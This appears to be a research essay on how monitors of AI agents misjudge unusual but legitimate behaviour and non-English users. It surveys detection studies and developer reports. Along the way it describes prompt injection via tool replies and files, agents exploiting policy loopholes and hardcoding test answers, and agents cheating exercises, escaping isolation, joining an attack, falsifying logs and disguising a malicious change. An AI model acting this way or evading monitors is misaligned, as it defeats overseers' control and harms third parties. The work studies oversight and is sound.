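1. It gives each tool a level according to where the tool comes in past runs. Looking up the accepted symptom keywords is level 1, asking for a recommendation is level 2, and the clinic's departments are level 3.
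2. It splits each run into units that pass through the levels once. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress produces two units, one that ends in orthopaedics and one that ends in psychiatry. The order in which the agent deals with the two departments therefore doesn't matter.
3. A language model turns each unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and then merges the rules for units that use the same tools. The merged rule might be "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

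Suppose a patient reports foot pain and the agent fetches the checklist for the ear, nose and throat department. The gateway logs requests for the symptom keywords, for a recommendation with "foot pain" as the input, and for the checklist. TraceAegis first checks whether this sequence of tools has occurred before. It has, because other patients needed the same department. A language model then compares the symptom with those in the merged rule, finds no match and raises an alert with a short explanation.

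This alert is right, but the same procedure could flag a good decision. Arm pain can signal a heart attack, so an agent may have good reason to send someone with arm pain to cardiology. If the past cardiology patients all had chest pain, the symptom will not match. Even if one earlier patient had arm pain, it might still not match, because the language model is instructed to keep the conditions found in most cases and remove outliers when it merges rules. The comparison is lenient in other ways, since one similar symptom is enough for a match and additional symptoms do not count against the agent.

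A sequence of tools that has never occurred before fails at the first check, whatever the reason for it. New runs can add relations between tools but never remove them. The baseline can therefore grow to include more legitimate behaviour, but a harmful sequence that got into the early records would stay in it.

### How well TraceAegis worked

Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Half the abnormal runs had new and malicious sequences of tools, for example because a tool's reply contained a command to ignore the agent's instructions. The other half had familiar sequences that did not fit the task, such as choosing psychiatry for a patient with back pain.

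The TraceAegis paper tests its method with several language models and compares it with the same models used alone as judges. It does not report false positive rates, but they can be calculated from the published precision and recall if the test included 300 benign runs. That number also reproduces nearly all the published accuracy figures.

| Language model and agent | Abnormal runs caught, model alone | Abnormal runs caught, TraceAegis | Benign runs flagged, model alone | Benign runs flagged, TraceAegis |
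|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, clinic | 78% | 97% | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, purchasing | 49% | 93% | 2% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 76% | 93% | 4% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, clinic | 76% | 93% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B, purchasing | 35% | 71% | About 1% | 22% |

TraceAegis detected many more abnormal runs in every row, but it also flagged more benign ones in four of the six rows. A false positive rate of 8% would mean about 80 false alerts for every 1,000 patients at a clinic where every run was normal. Half the test runs were abnormal, so precision would also be far lower in a workplace where violations are rare.

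The way the monitor described normal behaviour had a very large effect on false alarms. When the researchers stopped splitting the clinic agent's runs into units, the agent did the same work as before, but the monitor's description of it got worse. The version with GPT-OSS-120B then flagged roughly three-quarters of benign runs, and the one with DeepSeek-V3 flagged about half. In one example, the language model mixed up visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology in a single rule and left out the step of going to oncology.

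The team also tried TraceAegis on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 runs in which testers had tampered with the order of steps. In one, instructions hidden in a file led the agent to write its report before checking the running software. This is useful evidence that the method can find attacks outside an artificial test, but the researchers give no false positive rate for the company's ordinary runs.

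### LumiMAS and the adjustable threshold

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) monitors teams of agents that pass work to one another. It logs when each agent starts and finishes, every tool the agent uses and every call to its language model. It then trains autoencoders on normal runs and uses their reconstruction errors as anomaly scores.

One autoencoder works on about three dozen measurements, such as how long an agent took, how much text it processed and how often it repeated an action. A second works on the text the agents wrote, which a separate model has converted into numbers that represent its meaning. A third combines the compressed versions that the first two produce.

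A few of the measurements describe the user's request rather than the agent's conduct, such as the request's length and a complexity score that counts clauses, capital letters and exclamation marks. A user with an unusual writing style can therefore move a run away from the baseline before any agent acts.

The researchers simulated more than 2,000 benign runs for each of seven applications, including a trip planner, an Instagram post writer and a property adviser. They then tested each application on 200 further runs, half of which contained failures. Some failures came from the model, which made up facts or relied on stereotypes. Others came from attacks that put malicious instructions in the user's request or on a web page, or planted false information in the database the agents used as memory.

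The table compares the combined autoencoder with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used as a judge. It covers the applications built on one of the study's two software platforms.

| Failure | Caught, LumiMAS | Benign runs flagged, LumiMAS | Caught, judge | Benign runs flagged, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Stereotypes | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Instructions in the request | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
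| Instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| Poisoned memory | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

LumiMAS detected attacks best when they changed how the agents worked. The malicious web page sent the agents from one link to the next, which affected how long they took. Poisoned memory changed what the agents wrote but had little effect on how they worked, and the combined detector flagged benign runs slightly more often than poisoned ones. The autoencoder that used only the text did much better, catching 71% of poisoned runs and flagging 28% of benign ones, so adding the other measurements made the combined result worse.

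The judge's results varied even more. It flagged 87% of the benign runs of the Instagram application, although it was good at spotting stereotypes. It was given each agent's inputs and outputs, but no record of how the application normally behaved. Current judge models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these percentages are a poor guide to their false alarm rates.

An operator can adjust the threshold of LumiMAS. The researchers set it to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (the share of failures caught):

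F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The researchers chose their threshold on a separate set of runs, half of which contained failures. Flagging every run in such a set gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. The combined detector's F1 score was 0.66 for stereotypes and 0.54 for poisoned memory, so flagging everything would have done at least as well by this measure. If only 1% of runs contained failures, flagging everything would score 0.02. A company that copied the researchers' threshold would therefore probably get far too many alerts, and it would need realistic examples of both honest runs and failures to choose a better one.

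LumiMAS can also pass flagged runs to a second AI model, which sorts them by type of failure and can label them benign. This step cut the false positive rate by about 60% on average. But the model often misclassified attacks as cases of made-up facts, so its labels are less reliable than the drop in false positives might suggest.

### How varied the benign runs were

Each set of benign runs comes from one application with one kind of job, so even thousands of runs give a narrow picture of normal behaviour. The clinic agent always looks up symptoms, gets a recommendation and fetches checklists. Its benign runs averaged fewer than five tool calls, and the purchasing agent's averaged nine. AISI, by contrast, describes agents that work on difficult, open-ended tasks whose steps nobody could write out in advance.

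The TraceAegis tests include malicious new sequences and familiar sequences that are wrong, but no category for legitimate new sequences. Some benign test runs may have contained new combinations by chance, but the tests were not designed to measure how the monitor treats them. The published false positive rates therefore apply to an agent that keeps doing its usual job in its usual way.

Some of the abnormal runs could be legitimate in a real company. In one purchasing example, the user asks for a supplier audit, which is a service, but tells the agent to send the request to the equipment division. The agent obeys, and the test counts the run as abnormal. The user may well have made a mistake, but a real equipment division might have agreed to pay for the audit.

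Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that their detector depends on the application staying much the same. Rewording a task has little effect if the meaning stays similar, but replacing a tool usually requires retraining the detector. Until then, an agent that uses the new tool correctly may get a high anomaly score. Training takes little more than an hour on an ordinary processor, so it should not be a serious obstacle if there are enough benign runs with the new tool to train on.

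### Monitoring internal activity

Models may come to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more useful to monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

Anomaly detection in the strict sense records activations during runs that the developer trusts, and measures how far new ones lie from them. If *μ* is the average of the trusted activations and Σ describes how they vary together, a common anomaly score for a new activation *a* is

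*s*(*a*) = (*a* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*).

Distance counts for less in directions where the trusted activations already vary a lot. Checking activations could expose a model that reaches a normal-looking answer in an abnormal way. But activations also reflect the text's topic, language and style. If the trusted runs are all in English, a harmless request in Somali may get a high anomaly score for the same reason that a small group does in a dataset dominated by a larger one.

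Developers also use probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe trained on examples of good and bad conduct produces a risk score that depends on who labelled the examples. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. It built probes that detect this signal as the model works. These probes are promising for detecting reward hacking, but they will not necessarily recognise anything else.

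Another method turns activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must contain. A person or another model still has to decide whether the description shows anything wrong, because the text is not an anomaly score.

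The descriptions helped in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release by revealing cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents that had such descriptions were also better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made misbehave. In the audit, the researchers checked their findings with independent methods, which matters because the training behind the descriptions rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthfulness. There is less opportunity for such checks when a monitor screens everyday work.

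The descriptions can also contain traits a model has inferred about the user, such as gender or occupation. These are potential proxies even if the company has never recorded them.

According to Lindsey, it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations. There is room for improvement, since simple detectors that read activations have struggled to tell a model that is deliberately underperforming from one that is just bad at the task.

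### What developers published in 2026

In March, OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents. It was then built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it reviewed tool use and reasoning after sessions had ended and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from unusual local set-ups. It also said the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently, along with other cases.

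These figures suggest that the monitor has good coverage and catches known problems, but neither measures how often it is wrong about honest work. That would require the share of alerts that reviewers judged benign and a random check of runs that the monitor had passed.

By October the company's system had several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's work, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The aim is to let people intervene before an incident escalates. Several layers can reduce false alarms if each adds new evidence, but they will reduce them less if the later layers use the same baseline of normal behaviour as the earlier ones.

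Developers have also published individual cases. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, and Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. These cases show what real misconduct looks like, but developers choose them because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often honest behaviour looks the same. The USDA's studies of shops it had already caught have the same limitation.

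Regular figures would be more informative than selected cases. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes oversight of agents' actions as one of three things the public should be able to track, and includes a snapshot from inside the company. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own risk assessors' so they can monitor such figures and report incidents. They could then count the honest runs the monitors flagged as well as the incidents the monitors missed.

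## Whether monitors mistake unusual but legitimate strategies for misconduct

A monitor may flag an AI agent's solution because nobody expected it, even if the rules permit it and the user would welcome it. This would be the same kind of error as suspecting a Danish widow of fraud because she lives with her son's family.

Rule-breaking and exploiting a scoring flaw can both look like an unusual but legitimate strategy. An agent breaks a rule if it does something the operator has forbidden, even if its method is conventional. It exploits a scoring flaw if it gets a good score without doing the task, for example by writing a test's expected answers into a program instead of making the program work. A flag is correct in either case, even if the monitor raised it only because the run looked odd.

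These distinctions assume that somebody can say what the rules permit, which is sometimes hard even with the whole policy to hand.

### The airline booking

τ²-bench, a test from the company Sierra, gives agents simulated customer-service jobs. In one scenario, a distressed customer wants to change a flight but has a basic economy ticket, and the airline does not allow changes to those. The test expects the agent to refuse. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, published in November 2025, the company's new model found a way to help.

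1. The policy let all passengers change cabin, including those in basic economy, provided that the flights stayed the same.
2. The customer could therefore pay to move from basic economy to a higher class.
3. The ticket would then no longer be basic economy, and the policy allowed flight changes for the other classes.
4. The agent could now move the flights by two days.

The test scored this solution as a failure because its designers had not anticipated it. The announcement called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but said that clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

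The system card, Anthropic's technical report on the same model, is more critical of the upgrade, calling it a loophole and saying that the model reached an outcome the policy was designed to prevent. It also describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". The model seems to have acted out of sympathy. When a simulated customer needed to travel after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking".

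Both readings have some support. The sentence about changing cabin mentions basic economy by name, so its author had presumably thought about those tickets. The customer also pays more, which is how airlines normally sell flexibility. But the agent works for the airline, not the customer, and the airline had said it did not want these bookings changed.

According to the system card, the agent could also move the customer back to the cheaper class after changing the flights. If the customer keeps the better ticket, the airline has sold a flexible fare, but if the airline has to refund the difference, its restriction on cheap tickets has almost no effect. Both versions begin with the same steps, so a monitor could not tell them apart until the end.

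When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out any route to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the model had been trying to follow the policy as written, and that the wording was a large part of the problem.

When Anthropic corrected the airline test as well, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70% to 77.4%. The corrections fixed other faults too, so unexpected solutions cannot account for the whole increase. Still, the corrections turned a near tie into a lead of about ten points for the newer model.

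### Behavioural twins

A monitor cannot always settle such cases by examining the agent's behaviour more closely, as Canale and Soulis (2026) show in *Detecting Shadow AI*. They wanted to find AI agents that employees run on company laptops without approval. Such an agent typically keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but so does a lot of ordinary software.

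Canale and Soulis describe a running program *p* by two things: its behaviour *β*(*p*), such as which processes it starts and when it connects, and the identities *ι*(*p*) of the software and the services it contacts. Programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if

*β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) but *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*).

A detector that looks only at *β* must give both programs the same result. If *a* is an AI agent and *b* is not, the detector either misses *a* or wrongly flags *b*. This is admittedly trivial, but it means that no adjustment of the threshold can help.

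They tested this with small artificial agents. One agent contacted Anthropic's model service every few seconds and passed harmless commands to the computer. Its twin, a harmless program, ran the same script but contacted a public index of Python software instead. The full test had 12 agents and nine harmless programs, three of which were twins of agents. The table shows what each detector flagged in at least three of five runs.

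| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural rule for certain types of program | 9 | 4 |
| Behavioural rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Detector that also identifies the remote service | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine software package installation. The broader rule also flagged a code editor on one author's computer.

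The perfect result in the last row overstates the detector's accuracy. The detector caught two of the agents in only three runs out of five, and Canale and Soulis had corrected it after seeing its errors on some of the test programs. In a separate test, it missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediary the detector did not recognise. The behavioural rules were simple, and Canale and Soulis accept that finer details, such as the timing of a model's replies, might distinguish real agents from other software.

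Knowing that a program is an AI agent does not settle whether an employee may use it. Two people at different companies can run the same coding agent in the same way and contact the same service, when one company has approved the agent and the other has banned it. Canale and Soulis describe authorisation as "a property of identity and policy, not of behaviour".

The study concerns unapproved software, but the same logic applies to unusual strategies by approved agents. Suppose two agents each copy a customer database to an outside server. One user asked for this because the company is changing suppliers, and the other user asked for something else. A monitor that sees only the tool calls must flag both agents or neither. Knowing how rare such copying is does not help, because it is equally rare in both cases. To tell the agents apart, the monitor needs the user's request, the company's policy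 or an answer from someone with authority.

### How often AI judges flag harmless work

A judge model can read the request and the policy, so it can treat two similar-looking runs differently. But in the TraceAegis and LumiMAS tests, judge models still flagged between about 1% and 87% of benign runs, depending on the model and the task.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 samples, which paired each example of misconduct with a benign response to the same task. Models that missed less misconduct tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54).

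Yang and colleagues also told monitors to quote evidence whenever they reported misconduct. For violations of safety rules and permissions, the monitors then missed fewer cases but raised many more false alarms. The researchers suspect the instruction encouraged the monitors to read too much into the text.

A monitor trained on one kind of misconduct can learn to detect it well but become worse at judging other behaviour. A small model trained on insecure code caught every insecure program in the test and flagged only 3% of the secure ones, but it missed 86% of the cases in which a coding model had gamed its task. Another version, trained on answers that followed misleading cues, caught most kinds of misconduct but flagged between 64% and 93% of the benign samples.

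Most of these monitors were inexpensive models from 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The benign samples were also mainly conventional, such as the secure version of a program or the correct answer to a question. The false alarm rates therefore do not measure how the monitors would treat a legitimate solution that nobody had thought of.

The closest evidence on this question comes from computer security. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested AI models that look for signs of an attack in system logs. The models flagged a lot of benign activity, and their explanations suggested that they were reacting to oddly named files or other objects, and to large volumes of activity. We would expect this if the models treat oddity itself as suspicious. But a model's explanation may not give the real cause of its decision, and the logs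 recorded activity on computer systems in general, not AI agents choosing between strategies.

### Do AI judges prefer what is familiar?

There is much more research on AI judges that rate the quality of answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises the early work, in which researchers found that judges favoured their own answers and linked this to perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text. If the model gave the words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

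(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gave each word a probability of one in ten, the text has a perplexity of 10. A model's own writing tends to be predictable to it, so a judge model that scored predictable text higher would also score its own answers higher. For the same reason, it might score an agent lower for working or writing in an unfamiliar way.

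Newer studies suggest that familiarity is at most part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted answers by how familiar they were to each judge. If familiarity explained everything, self-preference should disappear among equally familiar answers. In the most familiar quarter, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 (1 means no self-preference) for programming tasks. For health questions it was only 1.03, so familiarity may explain most of the effect there.

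*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges leaned towards English answers over answers in other languages. Differences in perplexity accounted for only about 9 to 16% of the variation in their preferences (a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4), and the preference for English remained when the difference in perplexity was held constant. A monitor with this bias could treat an agent less favourably just because it works in Somali or Chinese, although nobody seems to have tested this.

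Style may also explain some of the apparent self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list. The sets had no writing style, but each model's selections still had a recognisable pattern. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, they did not favour their own. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of which model had made it.

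This is some evidence against the idea that judges distrust choices unlike their own, because the choices differed and the judges did not treat them as suspect. It also suggests a different risk, that a monitor might judge an agent more harshly if the agent is identified as running on another company's model.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judges differed considerably in how much they favoured unique content. A company could therefore choose a judge that is more tolerant of novelty, but it would first have to measure how tolerant each one is.

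All these studies concern which answer a judge prefers, and a judge can prefer a conventional answer without classifying the other as misconduct. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists agent tasks among those where self-preference still needs study.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have directly tested whether monitors flag unusual but legitimate strategies more often than usual ones. Such a test would need four kinds of run. The table gives an example of each for an agent asked to make a faulty program pass its tests.

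| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Correct the faulty line | Write the expected answers into the program |
| Unusual | Rewrite the program in another language | Get a second agent to alter the tests |

The error would occur in the bottom left cell, for which the TraceAegis tests had no category.

Researchers could collect several thousand runs of the same tasks by different models and count how often each method occurs. The people who wrote the rules would then decide which runs were permitted, without knowing which methods were rare. The researchers would apply the monitors to all the runs and compare the false positive rates for common and rare methods. If the true rates were 2% and 6%, about 370 permitted runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

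A judge might flag unusual runs more often because they are longer or harder to follow, rather than because they are unusual. A second experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the run the same and varying how common the agent's method is. The agent would use invented tools, so that the judge had no expectations about them from its training. Before judging the run, the judge would see 20 earlier runs in which the method was either common or rare. If it flagged the same permitted run more often when the method was rare, the rarity would have to be the cause. Bear and Knobe's study of normality used a made-up hunting tool for a similar purpose.

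The forbidden runs are needed as well. Without them, a monitor that never flagged anything would seem perfectly fair to unusual strategies.

### When strange conduct is real misconduct

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good example of why unusual behaviour is worth examining. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with the research group Redwood Research to reconstruct what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

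OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises and meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Some exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a service they used to install software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, most of them to find out how the exercise was scored. They joined even though they had identified the attack as outside their assigned task.

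It is extremely odd for agents to write notes to strangers in a software store, and a monitor would have been right to flag it. Posting a message required no permissions beyond those an agent needs to install software, so a monitor that checked only permissions could well have let the first messages through.

Even so, a baseline of past behaviour might not have caught them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. A monitor that learned what was normal from those runs could have treated the boards as ordinary.

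Investigating unusual runs can be worthwhile even when nearly all of them are innocent. Suppose that one unusual run in 500 involves serious misconduct and that a review costs $20. The company spends an average of $10,000 for each case it finds, which is cheap if the case is a break-in at another company. This justifies reviewing unusual runs, but it is a much weaker argument for stopping the agent's work before anyone has looked, because that also disrupts honest users.

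A reviewer also needs a better test than oddity to judge a flagged run. METR's June progress report (2026) rates incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded the user's intended scope and by what it did to conceal its actions. Neither measure depends on how common the conduct is. The airline agent would probably score low on both, since it tried to stay within the policy and its reasoning shows no attempt to hide anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went far beyond their task. In more than 7% of the records that METR and Redwood examined, agents had also made the log show false results for their commands, although those were small tests.

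Misconduct can also look ordinary. According to Greenblatt, one of the agents submitted a malicious change to a software project and gave it a misleading description. Coding agents routinely submit changes, so the form of the action would not have looked suspicious. Similarly, the monitors that Yang and colleagues tested missed many answers swayed by a user's views or a misleading hint, and raised few false alarms, probably because an answer that wrongly agrees with someone reads much like any other answer.

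### Mathematics, where a checker can judge the result

In some fields, a computer can check the result, so a strange method need not arouse suspicion. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with several hundred other results. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to compute an approximation even slightly better than the one the standard method gives.

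In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She said the new proof used "a completely new bizarre code" and called this "some alien craziness". She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. Aaronson wrote the next day that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the new proofs so far.

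A reviewer who judged the paper by how familiar its method looked might well have rejected it. But the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Lean doesn't compare a proof with typical ones, so an unusual method cannot count against it.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the 372 results had complete Lean certificates, and that the remaining task was to compare the formal statements with the original problems. Any mismatch between the two resembles the gap between the letter and the spirit of the airline's policy, but it is easier to fix because experts need to examine only the statement and its definitions, not the whole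 proof.

A checkable result is less useful when the method also matters. The hacking exercises also had a checkable result, a string of characters that was supposed to prove that an agent had broken into the target. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct string for any exercise without breaking in. Nobody can produce a valid proof without proving the theorem, though, because the steps of the argument are the result.

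Much of the work companies give agents is closer to the hacking exercises than to mathematics. An airline's computer can check whether the customer has a seat on the later flight, but not whether the agent should have provided it.

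## Who bears the false alarms when an AI agent is flagged

When a monitor wrongly stops an AI agent, the person who asked for the work does not get it. The welfare and credit cases are a guide to agents only if wrongful stops affect some people more than others, and the evidence for that is uneven.

### How far the comparison with a claimant goes

Unlike a benefit claimant, an AI agent belongs to no legally protected group and loses no income when it is suspended. Its operator can rerun a task that a monitor stopped, but a household cannot redo the past year. The operator also usually has a full log, while the small shops accused of trafficking had no way to show what they had sold.

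Reruns and logs may be less help to the person behind the agent. A rerun can undo a chance error, but a monitor that flags a request because of its language will probably flag it again. A log can clear someone only if a reviewer reads it, and the company normally controls both the log and the review.

Other features of fraud detection carry over almost unchanged to AI agents. The baseline still mostly reflects the majority, serious misconduct is still rare, and developers who train a new monitor on an old one's flags may pass on its errors. People whose tasks keep getting blocked may also leave, which keeps their honest work out of the baseline, although no developer seems to have published figures on this.

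AI safeguards can also act in secret, and people can't challenge a safeguard if they don't know it has acted. Anthropic at first hid some of the limits it had placed on using its model Claude Fable 5 to develop advanced language models. In June 2026 the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible, apologised, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined them.

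### From the agent's record to the user

A baker in Addis Ababa might write to her agent in Amharic, order flour at four in the morning and pay through an Ethiopian bank. These details all enter the agent's record, even though the agent chose none of them. If the baseline comes mainly from English-speaking office workers, her agent's honest work will look stranger than their agents' work. An agent that works for a blind user or shops for a household of nine might stand out too.

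The table separates what anyone has measured in agent monitoring in actual use from what rests on other evidence.

| Link | Measured in deployed agent monitoring? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's record reflects the user's circumstances | No | Obvious for language, inferred for disability and household |
| Monitors flag such users' honest work more often | No | A benchmark for language, and related systems for other traits |
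| Flags block tasks or close accounts | Partly, with no figures by group | Company totals that mix agents with ordinary chat |
| The user is worse off | No | A test of agents' answers when websites refuse them, and users' own accounts |

### Language and dialect

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They tested 19 guards, which are monitors that approve or block each tool call before the agent makes it. They used 1,220 steps from agents doing banking, travel and office tasks, and 868 of those steps were safe. They translated only the user's instruction, leaving the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the correct verdicts unchanged. To measure random variation, they also ran the English version with slightly different spacing.

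The table gives the false positive rate in English for six of the guards, and the change in percentage points after translation.

| Guard | English | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.7 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| TS-Guard | 7.1% | +3.6 | +2.8 | −2.2 | +1.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 43.8% | −7.6 | −3.8 | −5.3 | −3.8 |
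| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2% | −0.1 | +0.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Translating the request changed far more verdicts than rewording it in English did, so the guards were reacting mainly to the language rather than to unfamiliar phrasing.

A few percentage points can matter a great deal over a whole task. If each harmless step has a probability *f* of being blocked, the probability that at least one of *n* steps is blocked is

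1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For TS-Guard and a task of ten harmless steps, this gives 52% in English and 68% in German. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but in the test they clustered in a few requests. TS-Guard blocked 92% of the steps when the request for the highest-rated hotel in Paris was in Turkish, compared with 12% when it was in English. One Turkish speaker might therefore notice nothing, while another could hardly get anything done. The benchmark has only 58 different instructions, so the averages depend heavily on which requests it includes.

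The same test contains the best evidence against a general penalty for other languages. ShieldAgent blocked fewer harmless steps in all five of these languages, and the two strongest guards, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, barely changed. If other large developers follow OpenAI in using frontier models as monitors, their users may see little of this effect. People whose employer runs a small open model as a guard are more likely to be affected.

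Gemini's verdicts were so stable because they did not depend on the request. When the researchers removed the request, Gemini gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. A guard that doesn't use the request cannot be biased by the request's language, but it also cannot take into account any permission the user gave there for something unusual.

Some small guards became too lenient instead. Nemotron Nano 9B caught 54% of unsafe steps in English and about 47% in Amharic. Its Amharic-speaking users would be less protected against attacks but would not face more suspicion.

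People who write in Turkish often have Turkish emails and files too, but in this test the rest of each record stayed in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suspect that some guards reacted to the mismatch between a foreign request and the agent's English reasoning. A record entirely in Turkish could therefore produce more errors or fewer.

Filters that screen what people write to chatbots have similar problems. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports higher false positive rates outside English, especially in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. Its developers attribute this to the training data, in which harmful examples made up 28.7% of the Indic material and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian, compared with 45.4% of the English. A model about five times as large narrowed the gap, but the same two groups still lagged. The explanation is plausible but not obvious, because a classifier trained on fewer harmful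 examples in a language might also flag less.

Dialect can cause false alarms even within one language. In *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), three chatbots behind a filter for Bengali refused 73.3% of permitted requests in dialect or colloquial wording. That appears to be 11 requests out of 15, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of image generators' filters, includes a control that larger studies could copy. The researchers added typing errors to standard English prompts until, by a standard measure of similarity, they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. If a filter blocks the dialect prompts more often than the misspelled ones, unfamiliar spelling alone cannot explain the difference.

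However, a high error rate need not vary much by language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested one guard model that flagged 40–50% of harmless cases in ten of eleven languages. The kind of speech mattered more. The model flagged about 65% of replies arguing against hate speech, and 52% of cases where people used a slur for their own group positively. Its makers designed it to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech, so it might do better at that task.

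### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text, used in schools and universities, are the best-known example of software that wrongly suspects non-native speakers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors misclassified more than half of the TOEFL essays and made almost no mistakes on the American ones. The essays that all seven got wrong had unusually predictable wording, as measured by perplexity. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them. When the American essays were simplified, the detectors flagged more.

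The students were suspected because their writing was too predictable, which is nearly the reverse of an outlier detector's error. The detectors apparently treated varied vocabulary as a sign of a human author, a test that works better for people writing in their first language.

Newer results differ too much to treat AI detectors as a single thing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each paired with a version corrected by a professional editor. For manuscripts from before ChatGPT, any verdict of "AI-generated" was almost certainly false. Of 13 detectors, four flagged virtually all of these manuscripts and four flagged fewer than 1%.

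A false-alarm rate near 100% suggests a badly chosen threshold more than a bias against one group. A rate near zero is reassuring only if the detector also catches AI text, which cannot be tested on human manuscripts. The study also included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it did not measure a gap between native and non-native speakers.

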